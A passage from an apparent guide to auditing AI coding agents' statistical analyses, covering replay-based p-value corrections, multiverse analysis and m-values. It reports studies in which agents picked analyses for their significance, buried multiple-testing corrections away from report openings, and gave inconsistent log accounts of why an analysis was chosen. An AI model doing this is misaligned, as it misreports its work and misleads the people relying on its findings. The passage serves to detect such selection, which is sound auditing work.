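A program can do a large part of this work if the log is complete, but each check leaves something for a person who knows the subject:

| Check | A rule can detect | A person has to judge |
|---|---|---|
| Estimand | The plan asks for a difference and the report gives an odds ratio | Which effect matters to the hospital |
| Adjustment | The hospital measured a variable after treatment began | Whether the model lacks an important cause of readmission |
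| Missing values | The agent dropped 60 patients, all untreated | Why nobody tested them |
| Grouping | Treatment is constant within hospitals and the model ignores them | Whether doctors or regions also form groups |
| Leakage | The same patient is in both sets | Whether staff would know a variable's value when they need the prediction |
| Text and code | The formula contains a term that the report omits | Whether the direction of the result makes medical sense |

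Nesta's tests show how much agents depend on someone supplying that knowledge. In every run, Claude correctly combined a set of messy spreadsheets whose definitions stayed the same. In another set, the reporting method changed partway through. When Claude was only told to deal with changes "as appropriate", every run produced a clean-looking but wrong dataset. About 20% of runs succeeded when the prompt included the year of the change, and all of them did when it included the exact change. Nesta first used Claude Opus 4.6 and saw no visible improvement with the newer Fable 5. It doesn't give the number of runs.

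## Testing whether the agent chose the analysis for its result

The hospital's analysis could still mislead even if the cohort, joins and model are sound and the saved script returns the reported p-value of 0.04. In the earlier example, the agent first fitted a regression with age and sex and got a p-value of 0.20, then added kidney function and got 0.04. Both regressions are defensible, and both p-values are correct. The auditor has to find out whether the agent's choice between them depended on the result.

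### Why a correct p-value can mislead

A p-value comes with a guarantee about an analysis that someone chose in advance. If drug A does nothing, such an analysis gives a p-value of 0.05 or less in at most 5% of samples. For an analysis *q* and any threshold α,

Pr(*p* ≤ α) ≤ α.

The guarantee covers every sample the hospital might have collected, but the agent would report *q* for only some of them. If it tends to report *q* when *q* looks significant, then Pr(*p* ≤ α | the agent reports *q*) can be much larger than α. For example, an agent that runs six independent tests of useless drugs and reports the smallest p-value will find something significant at α = 0.05 in 1 − 0.95⁶ = 26% of samples.

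*Selective inference* is the branch of statistics that deals with questions chosen by looking at the data. Neufeld, Perry and Witten (2026) review its methods in *Inference conditional on selection* and illustrate the problem with a simple simulation. They generated results for several candidates with no real differences between them, picked the candidate with the highest result, and computed the usual 90% confidence interval for its true value. The interval contained that value in fewer than 1% of 2,000 simulated datasets. When one candidate was much better than the others, the interval contained the true value in about 89% of datasets, because the same candidate won nearly every time and chance had little influence on the choice.

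An agent can inflate the false-positive rate without looking for significance. Gunsilius and colleagues describe an agent that chooses an analysis with probability 1 − *p*, where *p* is the analysis's p-value, so it is only somewhat more likely to choose the analysis when *p* is small. When there is no true effect, 9.75% of the reported results still have a p-value of 0.05 or less, almost twice the expected 5%.

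### A corrected p-value from two probabilities

If the selection rule is known, it is easy to correct the p-value for it. *Selective inference is easier with p-values* (Sood, 2024) describes the rule as a function *s*(*x*), the probability that someone reports a test whose p-value is *x*. The corrected p-value is the area under *s* from 0 to the reported value, divided by the area from 0 to 1. If a journal publishes only results with *p* ≤ 0.05, a published 0.04 becomes 0.04/0.05 = 0.8.

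Nobody can write down *s* for a coding agent, but Gunsilius, Van Dijcke and Wüthrich show that two averages are enough. For a reported p-value *u*, the first average, *a*₁, is the probability that the agent chooses the same analysis on datasets where that analysis gives a p-value of *u* or less. The second, *a*₀, is the probability that it chooses that analysis on the other datasets.

If drug A does nothing, a valid p-value is at most *u* in a share *u* of datasets and larger in the remaining 1 − *u*. The agent therefore reports this analysis with a p-value of *u* or less in a share *u*·*a*₁ of all datasets, and with a larger p-value in a share (1 − *u*)·*a*₀. The corrected p-value is the first of these shares divided by their sum:

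*H*(*u*) = *u*·*a*₁ / (*u*·*a*₁ + (1 − *u*)·*a*₀).

In the hospital example, *u* is 0.04. Suppose *a*₁ is 0.6 and *a*₀ is 0.3, and imagine 1,000 datasets in which the drug has no effect:

| | Datasets | Agent chooses the regression with kidney function |
|---|---|---|
| That regression gives *p* ≤ 0.04 | 40 | 24 |
| That regression gives *p* > 0.04 | 960 | 288 |
| Total | 1,000 | 312 |

Of the 312 datasets for which this regression would be reported, 24 (7.7%) have a p-value of 0.04 or less. The corrected p-value is therefore 0.077, which is no longer significant at the 5% level.

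The *selection multiplier* is *H*(*u*)/*u*, here 0.077/0.04 = 1.92. It equals the probability that the agent chooses the analysis when the p-value is 0.04 or less (0.6), divided by the probability that it chooses the analysis across all datasets (0.312). If *a*₁ and *a*₀ are equal, the multiplier is 1 and the reported p-value needs no correction, however many regressions the agent ran. If the agent never chooses the analysis when its p-value is above 0.04, the corrected value is 1 and the result is no evidence of an effect.

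### How the replays estimate those probabilities

The hospital has one dataset, not 1,000, so it has to make smaller ones from its own records. For the 800 patients, the procedure could be:

1. Draw random subsets of 80 patients.
2. Run the agent's saved script on each subset, and sort the subsets by whether the p-value is at most 0.04.
3. Replay the agent once on each subset.
4. Ask each replay to state its model and null hypothesis, then show it the original analysis and ask whether the two are the same.
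5. Compute the share of matches in each group of subsets, which gives estimates of *a*₁ and *a*₀.

If the drug has no effect, only about 4% of subsets will give a p-value of 0.04 or less, so getting 100 of them takes about 2,500 draws. This takes little compute because the hospital needs only the script to sort the subsets, and it can discard the surplus ones without running the agent on them.

It can also save replays by dividing them unequally between the groups. Gunsilius and colleagues run a small pilot to estimate the two probabilities, then calculate the division that gives the most precise answer. With probabilities of 0.6 and 0.3, about 35% of the replays would go to the subsets with low p-values. In their experiments, this reduced the replays needed by a factor of three to five.

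#### Why no patient appears twice in a subset

Statisticians often create new datasets with the *bootstrap*, which draws records with replacement, so the same patient can appear several times. This is fine for many formulas, but an agent can notice the duplicates and react to them. If the hospital drew 80 patients from 800 this way, the chance of at least one repeat would be 98%. The agent might then remove the duplicates or change its model, which it wouldn't have done with the original data.

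Drawing without replacement avoids this. If the patients are independent, a random subset of 80 also has the same distribution as a new sample of 80, before accounting for the agent's choice. The codebook must match the subset too. In early trials, agents noticed that the codebook's sample size differed from the data's and spent part of the run trying to explain why, so Gunsilius and colleagues began changing the codebook's sample size for each replay.

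There is a further reason to keep the subsets small. The agent chose its regression on the full dataset, which may therefore have unusual features that favour that choice, and large subsets would inherit them. If *m* is the subset size, *n* the full size and ρ the overall probability of choosing the analysis, the resulting error in any selection probability is at most

√((*m*/2*n*) · ln(1/ρ)).

For the hospital, the bound is √(0.05 × ln(1/0.312)) = 0.24. An error of 24 percentage points would ruin the estimate, but the bound is for the worst possible agent, and the real error is probably much smaller. The bound shrinks towards zero as the subsets become a smaller fraction of the data, so the method is safest with large datasets.

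### Tests on data with no effect

The main experiment used the simulated job programme described earlier, in which every true effect is zero. Agents could choose among nine outcomes, two follow-up dates and any group of participants. Their instructions were to report "one compelling, defensible finding" to motivate the team's next study and to discuss the alternatives. Across about 100 datasets, the share of reports that led with a significant result ranged from 54% for Claude Opus 5.5 to 98% for GPT-6-Luna, a smaller OpenAI model.

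Gunsilius and colleagues then applied the correction to Luna's results. They counted a result as significant only if the upper 95% confidence bound for the corrected p-value was below 0.05. They repeated the test on data from three published experiments, after shuffling the treatment or inventing one so that it could have no effect. They also repeated it on simulated data in which the programme raised employment.

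| Data | Significant by the agent's p-value | Significant after correction | Significant with a test fixed in advance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated, no effect | 98.0% | 5.1% | about 5% |
| Three real studies, no effect | 97.1% | 5.9% | about 5% |
| Simulated, employment up 6.2 points | 100% | 49.5% | 78.8% |
| Simulated, employment up 9.6 points | 100% | 87.9% | 99.0% |

In the simulated data with no effect, the correction multiplied p-values by a median of 19, so a typical reported p-value of 0.01 would become about 0.19. The correction removed nearly all the false findings, but it also missed half of the smaller real effects.

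The 5.1% comes from only 99 datasets, so it is consistent with a true rate anywhere from about 2% to 11%. It also depends partly on how the researchers treated failures. In 19 of the 99 cases, none of the 640 replays chose the original analysis, so there was no estimate, and the researchers counted the result as not significant. That rule is cautious, but it means a hospital could run 640 replays and get no estimate.

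A separate test is better evidence that the arithmetic works with a real agent, because the researchers knew the right answer. They gave Luna a menu of 108 regressions and told it which rule to follow when choosing one. Three of the rules led to the same regression on the full data, with the same p-value of 0.026:

| Rule given to the agent | Chosen again when *p* ≤ 0.026 | Chosen again otherwise | Multiplier | Corrected p-value | Exact answer |
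|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always report this regression | 100 of 100 | 100 of 100 | 1.00 | 0.026 | 0.026 |
| Report the most negative result | 32 of 199 | 23 of 200 | 1.38 | 0.035 | 0.038 |
| Report this regression if it is negative and significant, otherwise the most negative result | 198 of 200 | 9 of 200 | 14.31 | 0.366 | 0.350 |

An auditor who looked only at the reported regression couldn't tell these cases apart, because the code, data and estimate are identical in all of them. But under the last rule, the p-value is almost meaningless.

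### Two published questions, analyzed again

#### The minimum wage and fast-food jobs

In 1994, the economists David Card and Alan Krueger compared fast-food restaurants in New Jersey, which had raised its minimum wage from $4.25 to $5.05 an hour, with restaurants in Pennsylvania, which hadn't. Gunsilius and colleagues gave Luna the data on 410 restaurants and asked for the "most statistically compelling finding" among the analyses it could justify. Luna reported that the wage increase added 2.97 employees per restaurant (p = 0.0252).

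They then replayed the agent on 3,000 subsets of 150 restaurants. It chose the same analysis in 12.6% of replays where the p-value was at or below the reported value, and in 7.2% of the others. The multiplier is 1.72, and the corrected p-value is 0.0433 with an upper confidence bound of 0.052, so the result just fails the stricter test.

Much of the selection came from how agents measured employment and whether they adjusted for the restaurant chain. Agents chose an option between 2 and 12.6 times as often when it gave the lowest p-value on their data. Yet an AI reviewer judged 98.5% of the analyses methodologically sound. Checking each model for mistakes would not have revealed this selection, because nearly every option was reasonable.

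The saved scripts would not have revealed it either, because in 97.9% of replays the agent ran an analysis directly from the command line before it wrote any script file.

The stronger GPT-6.1-Sol had a similar multiplier of 1.98, but Claude Sonnet 5.5's was 1.00. Sonnet declined the request to lead with the most compelling result in about 97% of its replays. It mentioned Card and Krueger in 18.7% of sessions, so it may have memorized the published analysis, but disguising the data raised the multiplier only to 1.01. Sonnet can still select results for significance, since it led with a significant finding on 74% of the simulated datasets with no effect. An auditor therefore can't assume that an agent that behaved well on one task will behave well on another.

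#### Immigration and support for welfare

The prompt for the other reanalysis came from an invented team that favours more open immigration and wanted a brief on whether immigration weakens support for social programmes. The data covered 154,921 people in 46 countries. Luna fitted the same regression to six survey questions and led with the one on support for the unemployed. A 10-percentage-point higher share of immigrants was associated with 4.6 points less support on a 100-point scale (p = 0.0123).

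The other regressions are described in Luna's log as a "breadth check, not a result-driven decision", but the agent's stated reason there for choosing the unemployment question is that it had "the clearest negative estimate". The replays support the second description. The agent chose this analysis in 79 of the 500 replays where its result was at least as significant as reported, and in 32 of the other 500. The multiplier of 2.42 raises the p-value to 0.0299.

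The result stays significant even at the upper confidence bound, so evidence of selection doesn't mean that a finding is false. It also doesn't show bias towards the team's views, because the estimate went against those views and agents working for a team with the opposite views often chose the same analysis.

### Why the agents' own corrections fell short

Agents often notice that they have run many tests and correct for this themselves. The simplest method, the *Bonferroni correction*, multiplies each p-value by the number of tests. Holm's method, a refinement, makes the same adjustment to the smallest p-value but adjusts the rest less. In the hospital example, the agent ran two regressions, so Bonferroni would raise the p-value from 0.04 to 0.08, close to the 0.077 from the replays.

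That agreement is a coincidence. If the regression with age and sex had given 0.03, the agent might have stopped there, counted one test and made no correction. The number of tests it counts therefore depends on the data, but the correction is valid only if the list of tests is fixed in advance and includes every analysis the agent might have reported.

The minimum-wage data show how unstable the count of specifications is. On the full dataset, GPT-6.1-Sol counted 26 and used Holm's method to raise its p-value from 0.027 to 0.70. On the subsets, its count ranged from 6 to 194. The replays produced 129 distinct analyses, and correcting for 38 would be enough to raise the p-value to 1. The list of 26 was too short for a valid correction, yet correcting for it still made the finding nonsignificant. The replay correction gave a p-value of 0.053, because the agent's choice of analysis depended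 only moderately on the result.

Even with a complete list of the analyses the agent tried, a Bonferroni correction guarantees coverage only on average across the possible choices, not for each one. Neufeld and colleagues simulated a contest with one truly superior candidate and used Bonferroni to widen the 90% intervals. The winner's interval contained its true value 98.3% of the time overall, but only 81.1% of the time, below the intended 90%, when the wrong candidate won. They acknowledge that statisticians disagree about which guarantee matters more, and that a guarantee for each possible choice can leave a test with almost no power.

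The agents also tended to put their corrections where a busy reader would miss them. On the simulated data with no effect, Gunsilius and colleagues checked every report that led with a significant finding:

| Agent | Reports that led with a significant finding | Of these, applied a correction | Of these, gave the corrected value in the opening |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6-Luna | 98% | 58% | 7% |
| GPT-6.1-Sol | 88% | 100% | 25% |
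| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 74% | 100% | 7% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 54% | 96% | 10% |

About two-thirds of Sonnet's openings did say that the finding failed, for instance because it was consistent with chance, which would have given their readers some warning. Only 1% of Luna's openings said that the finding failed.

The corrections can also discard real effects. Sol reported the same analysis in each of 49 simulated datasets with a true effect on employment. Its own treatment of the p-values kept 30 of the findings, while a correction for how it selected that analysis kept 39.

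### When the replay correction can fail

The correction starts from the reported p-value, so it can't fix one that was already wrong, such as the 0.016 from the regression that ignored the grouping of patients by hospital.

The method also assumes that each analysis has one fixed way of computing its p-value. In the replays, analyses that differ only in the type of standard error count as the same analysis. If an agent got a p-value of 0.09 with clustered standard errors and then got 0.03 with ordinary ones, the multiplier would not account for the switch, so the auditor has to look for it in the log.

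#### Reports and matches

In each replay, the agent has to describe its analysis accurately and judge correctly whether it matches the original. If it overlooks the same share of true matches in both groups of subsets, the correction is unaffected, because it depends only on the ratio of *a*₁ to *a*₀. False matches, however, change that ratio. If the hospital's agent wrongly declares a match in 10% of the replays that chose a different analysis, the estimates become 0.64 and 0.37 instead of 0.6 and 0.3, and the corrected p-value drops from 0.077 to 0.067.

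False matches do much more damage when the agent rarely chooses the analysis without a significant result. In the simulated job programme, only 0.3% of replays without a significant result matched, so a few false matches could greatly reduce the multiplier. For the minimum-wage study, Gunsilius and colleagues had Sol review Luna's matches, and they recommend using a stronger model whenever the agent is weak. An auditor could also read a sample of the matches, starting with those from subsets with high p-values.

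#### Behaviour that changes with sample size

The replays measure what the agent does with 80 patients, but the auditor wants to know what it would do with 800. The method requires the multiplier to be about the same at both sizes, or at least no smaller on the subsets. More replays can't correct for a difference between the two sizes, because they only make the estimate for 80 patients more precise.

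The immigration study gives some reason for concern. On the full data, the agent led with the same analysis in 13 of 20 reruns. On subsets of 16 of the 46 countries where that analysis was at least as significant as reported, the agent led with it in only about 16% of replays. This doesn't prove that the multiplier changed, since both selection probabilities could have fallen in proportion, but the agent did behave differently with fewer countries. The subsets also contain a much larger fraction of the countries than the theory assumes.

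If the hospital gives its agent a vague prompt, such as "find me something interesting", the agent may choose a different question in each replay and never return to the original. The replays then give little or no information, as in the 19 cases without a match.

#### Patients who aren't independent

The units the auditor draws must be independent. If a patient has several hospital stays, the auditor should draw the patient and keep all the stays together. If treatment varies by hospital, the auditor has to draw whole hospitals, and a tenth of 36 hospitals is only three or four. Few regressions would behave normally on so small a sample. The method doesn't cover time series or neighbouring regions, which are harder still.

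#### Prompts revised after the first result

Suppose the agent had stopped after its first regression, and a hospital analyst who saw the p-value of 0.20 had asked it to adjust for kidney function. Every replay that included this request would fit the adjusted regression, whatever the data looked like. The multiplier would be 1, even though the analyst chose the adjustment because of the result. The auditor should therefore check the log for messages the user sent after the agent first reported an estimate. If any of them could have shaped the analysis, the replays can't measure all of the selection.

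### Cheaper ways to deal with selection

The replay method takes more resources than the other available remedies, but it is one of the few an auditor can still use after the agent has seen all the data.

| Remedy | When it has to start | Main cost | What the auditor still has to check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Preregistration | Before anyone sees the data | Less freedom to explore | Whether the agent followed the plan |
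| Data splitting | Before the run | Fewer patients for the final test | Whether the agent stayed out of the reserved data |
| Counting specifications | After the run, if the log is complete | Time to read the log | How far the results influenced the choice |
| Replay | After the run | Hundreds or thousands of agent runs | Whether the assumptions hold |

*Preregistration* means recording the hypothesis, measures and analysis plan before collecting the data. *Reproducibility* (2025), a paper on AI governance, explains that preregistration lets reviewers distinguish predictions from explanations devised after seeing the results. Researchers generally recommend it, although it can be stressful and lengthen projects. If the hospital's prompt had specified the regression with kidney function and the agent had followed it, the p-value of 0.04 would need no correction for selection.

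If the data already exist, a registration date is weak evidence that the analysis was planned before anyone saw the results. *Mitigating LLM-based p-Hacking by Preregistering for the Next LLM* (2026) raises this problem for studies that use a language model to produce or label their data. A researcher can run the model, look at the result and change the analysis before registering a plan. The remedy proposed in the title is to register for a model that isn't available yet. Hospital records have a similar weakness, but a log of every access to the tables could show whether anyone opened them before the plan was final.

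*Data splitting* gives the agent more freedom. The hospital could let it explore data from 400 patients without restriction, then run the chosen script once on the other 400. The final test would still be valid even if the agent tried a hundred regressions and the analyst revised the prompt after each one, as long as the agent had no access to the reserved patients' data.

Splitting the data reduces statistical power, but the replay test reduces it by about as much. In the simulated job programme, a test fixed in advance detected the two real effects 78.8% and 99.0% of the time. By the usual formula, the same test on half the participants would detect them about 50% and 86% of the time. The replay test detected them 49.5% and 87.9% of the time. This comparison slightly favours splitting, because an agent with only half the data would more often pick an outcome with no real effect. Still,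 splitting looks like the better choice for a hospital that plans ahead and has plenty of patients, since it needs no replays and far fewer assumptions.

Splitting works less well with small or uneven samples. *Data thinning for convolution-closed distributions* (2023) compared splitting the list of observations with thinning, which divides each observation into two independent parts. The two methods performed almost identically on large samples of similar observations. Splitting did worse on a small sample with one highly influential point, because all the information from that point had to go to one side. However, thinning works only for certain types of distribution.

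Specifications are easy to count in a complete log, but the count is a poor measure of selection. Sonnet reported looking at about 30 results on the full minimum-wage data and still had a multiplier of 1.00. An agent could also choose its age groups based on a chart of readmissions by age, then fit only one regression. A high count is a good reason to investigate further, but the correction can't be calculated from it. The *m-value* from *The Agentic Garden of Forking Paths* (2026) also needs a set of alternative analyses, but it measures how unusual the reported result is among them, not whether the agent selected it for its p-value.

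If each run of the hospital's agent takes ten minutes, 640 replays take about 107 hours of agent time, although many can run at once. That may be worthwhile before the hospital changes how it treats patients, but not for every internal report. If the decision can wait, the hospital could instead run the saved script once on patients discharged after the agent finished the analysis. The agent never saw those patients' data, so the data can't have influenced its choice of analysis.

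## Comparing the reported result with other defensible analyses

An agent can choose an analysis before seeing any estimate and still report an unusual result. If the hospital's prompt had specified the regression with kidney function, the p-value would need no correction for selection, but the hospital would still want to know whether other reasonable regressions on the same 800 patients give a similar answer.

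### Multiverse analysis and specification curves

In a *multiverse analysis*, the analyst lists the reasonable options for each choice, runs every combination and reports all the results. The twelve analyses of stars near the centre of the Milky Way, described earlier, were a small multiverse analysis. In the hospital, an analyst could enter age as a number or in ten-year bands, include kidney function or leave it out, start from a patient's first stay or latest stay, and use a logistic or a linear regression. These choices give 2 × 2 × 2 × 2 = 16 analyses. Six more choices with two options each would bring the total to 1,024.

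A *specification curve* plots the estimates from lowest to highest and marks the choices behind each one underneath. If the highest estimates all come from analyses that include kidney function, a reader can see this from the marks lined up beneath them.

Whoever writes the list of options can be as selective about the list as about a single analysis. Bertran, Fogliato and Wu (2026), in *Many AI Analysts, One Dataset*, call this a persistent challenge, because an analyst can justify a list of "reasonable" options after seeing how they affect the result. A list made by hand also contains only the options its writer thought of.

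### The m-value

*The Agentic Garden of Forking Paths*, by Jiacheng Miao, Jonathan Pritchard and James Zou, proposes letting AI agents generate the alternatives and then summarizing the comparison in one number, the *m-value* (short for multiverse value). Let *t*₀ be the reported result, such as an estimate or a z-statistic. Let *T* be the result of a defensible analysis of the same data, drawn at random from a distribution that the auditor has declared. Then

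*m* = 2 × min{Pr(*T* ≤ *t*₀), Pr(*T* ≥ *t*₀)}.

The auditor finds the share of analyses with a result at least as low as the reported one and the share with a result at least as high, then doubles the smaller share. The doubling allows for results that are either unusually low or unusually high, as in a two-sided p-value.

Suppose the hospital's first regression, with age and sex, estimated that the readmission rate was 4 points higher with drug A, and the reported regression, with kidney function, estimated that it was 6.5 points higher. Of 1,000 defensible analyses of the same patients, 12 give 6.5 points or more. The smaller share is 12/1,000 = 0.012, so the reported regression has an m-value of 2 × 0.012 = 0.024. If 150 of the analyses give 4 points or more, the first regression has an m-value of 2 × 0.15 = 0.30.

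The reported regression's p-value of 0.04 answers a different question. To compute it, a statistician keeps the analysis fixed and considers other samples the hospital might have collected if the drug had no effect. For the m-value, the auditor keeps the data fixed and considers other analyses the agent might have run. Miao, Pritchard and Zou suggest reading the two together:

| | Large m-value | Small m-value |
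|---|---|---|
| Small p-value | Robust signal: other analyses tend to agree | Fragile: the result depends on an unusual analysis |
| Large p-value | No effect | Inconsistent: other analyses tend to find something different |

Two of these labels are stronger than the evidence supports. A p-value can be large because the hospital had too few patients to detect a real effect, and a "robust signal" can come from a mistake that most of the analyses share.

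A report picked at random from the declared distribution would have an m-value below 0.05 in 5% of cases. The m-value is therefore a calibrated measure of how unusual a report is, but it isn't the probability that the report is wrong.

With *K* independent analyses, the standard error of the estimated m-value is about √(*m*(2 − *m*)/*K*). For the hospital this is 0.007, which gives a 95% interval from about 0.010 to 0.038. The true uncertainty is larger if one agent run contributes many of the analyses, because each new model in a run builds on the earlier ones. Miao, Pritchard and Zou therefore calculate the uncertainty by resampling whole runs.

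### Agents with opposed beliefs

The *Agentic Bootstrap* procedure collects the alternative analyses. It gives agents different beliefs about the question so that they try a wider range of analyses, and it logs every model they fit. Miao, Pritchard and Zou first tested how much such beliefs affect what an agent reports.

They chose four questions that researchers disagree about: how immigration affects support for the welfare state, how coffee affects health, how social media affects teenagers' mental health, and how the balance between two groups of gut bacteria affects body mass index. For each question, they wrote two opposing beliefs and gave each belief to 20 agents, all running Claude Sonnet 4.6 in Claude Code. For example, one prompt described a scientist who wanted much tougher immigration laws, and its counterpart described one who wanted them relaxed. Both prompts called for a rigorous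 analysis without specifying a result.

Each agent fitted ten models in each of ten rounds, and it could use the results so far to decide what to try next. It then picked one of its 100 models as its finding. The 160 agents therefore fitted 16,000 models and reported 160.

On immigration, the two groups' average estimates differed by 0.020. For each percentage point added to the immigrant share of the population, the pro-immigration agents' estimate of the change in support for welfare was 2 percentage points higher. The other three questions showed the same pattern. A gap of 0.008 remained even after the researchers shuffled the immigration figures among countries and survey years, which removed any real relationship from the data.

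#### The disputed human comparison

Human researchers with opposed views had differed by 0.028 on the same question, so the agents reproduced 72% of the human gap. The human results come from the project in which dozens of teams analyzed the same immigration data. *Ideological bias in the production of research findings* (Borjas and Breznau, 2026) examined 71 of those teams, which had fitted 1,253 regressions in total. Before the analysis, the researchers had stated whether they wanted tougher or more relaxed immigration laws.

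The average estimate was 0.014 for pro-immigration teams, −0.008 for moderate teams and −0.019 for anti-immigration teams, of which there were only nine. The raw gap of 0.033 between the pro- and anti-immigration teams grew to 0.085 after adjustment for the teams' disciplines, skills, experience and size. Miao, Pritchard and Zou sorted 42 of the teams by whether they expected immigration to reduce support for welfare, rather than by the laws they wanted. The 72% figure might be quite different with the other definition.

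Even the existence of the human gap is disputed. In *Fragile Evidence for an Ideological Bias in the Production of Research Findings*, Auspurg and Brüderl (2026) argue that a coding error excluded 80 data points from four teams whose results contradicted the claim. When they corrected the error, the effect of ideology was no longer statistically significant. In *A Lack of Robustness in Robustness Checking from Auspurg and Brüderl*, Borjas and Breznau (2026) reject the criticism. The 72% is therefore weak evidence about how closely agents resemble people. The dispute doesn't affect the gap between the agents, because the researchers assigned the agents' beliefs and kept everything else the same.

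#### What reviewers could see

Reviewers passed most of the analyses, so review often gave no reason to reject one of two opposed findings. An AI reviewer, GPT-5.4 in Codex, found no major methodological error in 137 of the 160 reports (86%), and its pass rates didn't differ significantly between the opposed beliefs. People with PhD-level training in statistics then reviewed a sample of 40, three to each analysis, and a majority of the three passed 31 (78%).

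The AI reviewer agreed with the human majority on 28 of the 40 analyses, fewer than the 31 it would have matched by passing every analysis. The human reviewers also often disagreed with one another.

Both kinds of reviewer judged a structured summary of the outcome, sample, variables, model and standard errors, which is about what a published paper provides. They saw neither the data nor the code, so "defensible" in this research means that an analysis sounds reasonable as described. The reviewers would probably have passed an analysis whose join repeated some patients. An AI agent had also checked each script before the review and repaired its standard errors where it thought this necessary.

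#### Exploration and selection

According to the logs, agents with opposed beliefs got nearly identical average estimates on all four questions in the first round. The gap widened over the next nine rounds, as the two groups explored different kinds of model. It widened again when each agent picked its finding, because that finding matched the agent's assigned belief more closely than its average model from the tenth round did.

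Two agents responded very differently to almost the same result, a small negative estimate from a simple regression. The anti-immigration agent recorded it as a consistent sign that immigration reduces support for welfare. The pro-immigration agent suspected that other differences between countries explained it, and planned to adjust for them. Either response could be good practice, but agents that question only unwelcome results will bias their findings towards the answer they started with.

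Some choices strongly affected the sign of the estimate. Analyses that measured immigration by the share of residents born abroad usually gave negative results, while those that measured yearly migration tended towards positive ones. The odds of using a measure of yearly migration were 2.2 times as high for pro-immigration agents as for anti-immigration agents. However, the pro-immigration agent also planned an adjustment for countries that tended to make results more negative, which worked against its side.

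### A reference distribution for about $100

Miao, Pritchard and Zou computed m-values for the immigration question by pooling all the models logged by the two groups and by 20 agents with no stated belief. The 60 runs produced about 6,000 models, and 4,392 remained after the researchers removed unusable results and those that failed the AI review. Each run cost about $1.68, so all 60 cost about $100. The pooled models can be reused for any claim about the same question and data.

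About 71% of the estimates were negative, and the middle 95% of the z-statistics ran from −5.3 to 2.9 (values beyond ±1.96 are significant at the 5% level). The middle 95% of the estimates covered a range 2.8 times as wide as the average analysis's confidence interval, so for this question the choice of analysis created much more uncertainty than the limited sample did.

The researchers then computed an m-value for each of 897 regressions by the 42 human teams. If these regressions had been random draws from the agents' distribution, 5% would have had an m-value below 0.05, but 13.5% did. Among statistically significant results, the share was 40% for the human teams and 16.7% for the agents.

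Miao, Pritchard and Zou consider this consistent with substantial selective reporting, but there are other possible explanations. About a fifth of the human regressions used types of model that the agents never tried, and a few teams with unusual methods could account for many of the low m-values. The teams also reported about 21 regressions each, rather than a single favourite.

One human regression had a p-value of practically zero (its z-statistic was −12.2) but an m-value of 0.03, meaning that only about 1.5% of the agents' analyses gave a result at least as negative. A result with a z-statistic of −5 would have an m-value above 0.05, because enough of the agents' results are that negative. The m-value is therefore a lenient test when defensible analyses disagree widely.

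#### Keeping the report's method fixed

An auditor can make a narrower comparison by giving agents the method described in the report and letting them decide only what it doesn't specify. Bertran and colleagues did this with one human team's analysis of whether football referees give more red cards to players with darker skin. The agents could depart from the team's method where they thought it necessary, but their estimates still clustered around the team's estimate, so the details missing from the description mattered little. If agents given the hospital's one-sentence method produced widely scattered estimates, the auditor would know that the report omits something important.

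### Why experiments disagree about the effect of beliefs

Bertran and colleagues found that beliefs alone had a much smaller effect. They tested four models from Anthropic and Alibaba's Qwen family on three questions, about football referees, an experiment with AI coding tools, and television news and political views. In some prompts, they described the hypothesis as plausible or implausible. In others, they told the agent to search for the strongest supporting evidence, and in the most extreme of these they also told it to hide this.

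The share of runs in which the agent concluded that the hypothesis was supported differed by 34 to 66 percentage points between the most skeptical and the most confirmation-seeking prompts. Calling the hypothesis plausible instead of implausible made a modest difference. An AI auditor with access to the full transcripts accepted 3,303 of the 4,946 runs. It rejected 57% of runs with the most extreme prompt and 23% of runs with a neutral one. Removing the rejected runs narrowed the differences but didn't eliminate them.

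*AI Coding Agents in Social Science: Methodologically Diverse, Empirically Consistent, Interpretively Vulnerable* mainly reports results on the same immigration data. The researchers added one sentence to the prompt, telling the agent that it believed immigration reduces support for welfare. Claude Code and Codex changed some of their methods, but each agent's average across all its estimates moved only from −0.008 to −0.007.

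Another prompt asked the agents to select the results that best matched the hypothesis. Claude Code's estimates again changed little, but it declared the hypothesis supported in 90% of runs, up from 10%. Codex did so in 25% of runs, up from 15%, a difference that could be chance with 20 runs per prompt.

| | *The Agentic Garden of Forking Paths* | Bertran and colleagues | *AI Coding Agents in Social Science* |
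|---|---|---|---|
| Belief in the prompt | A paragraph for one side or the other, with a reminder in every round | The hypothesis is plausible, or implausible | One sentence against immigration, or nothing |
| Task | Fit 100 models and pick one | Estimate a quantity fixed in advance | Design a test and fit any number of models |
| Measure | The estimate picked | Share of runs that declare support | Average of all estimates, and share of runs that declare support |
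| Effect of the belief | Clear gap on all four questions | Modest | None detected |

The prompts may explain much of the difference. Miao, Pritchard and Zou had every agent "recall your perspective on this research question" before each round, ten times in all. They also compared two opposed beliefs, which should produce a larger gap than comparing one belief with none.

The tasks also differed. An agent that must fit 100 models has many chances to follow its belief, and the gap was close to zero after the first ten models. Freedom to choose what to estimate can't be the whole explanation, since Miao, Pritchard and Zou still found a gap when they fixed the outcome and the measure of immigration in advance.

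The choice of measure matters too, because the average of all the models an agent fitted barely changes when the agent picks the most convenient one as its finding. But in the 100-model task, the gap already appeared in the averages for each round, before any agent picked a finding. The studies also used different AI models, and none varied the prompt, task and measure one at a time, so nobody knows which matters most.

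An m-value can't detect the change in Claude Code's verdicts, because it compares estimates, and the estimates hardly changed. Many of the agent's plans included a rule for when to call the hypothesis supported, such as requiring four of six estimates to be negative and significant. Under the prompt to find support, 12 of its 20 plans had no such rule, and the agent declared support in at least 10 of those 12 runs. An auditor should therefore check whether the plan included a rule and whether the conclusion follows from it. The hospital's rule could be to call drug A harmful only if the whole 95% confidence interval is above zero.

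### When the unusual analysis is the correct one

The m-value's main weakness is that it measures a result against other analyses, most of which may be wrong. Suppose 980 of the 1,000 hospital analyses share the timing error that makes drug A look protective, and the other 20 avoid it and give estimates near zero. A correct report of zero, with 10 analyses at or above it, has an m-value of 0.02, while a wrong report from the middle of the 980 has one close to 1. The AI review might not remove the faulty analyses, because a short summary can make them sound reasonable.

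Reviewers may favour conventional analyses for the same reason. In the immigration study with human analysts, participants rated other teams' methods without seeing the results, and moderate teams received the highest average score. Borjas and Breznau point out that an unconventional method may still come closer to the truth than the usual ones.

Their own work may contain an error that many analyses share. They ran 883 versions of their regression, and 88.2% of them showed an effect of ideology with a p-value below 0.10. If Auspurg and Brüderl are right about the coding error, most or all of the 883 versions probably inherited it from the same prepared data.

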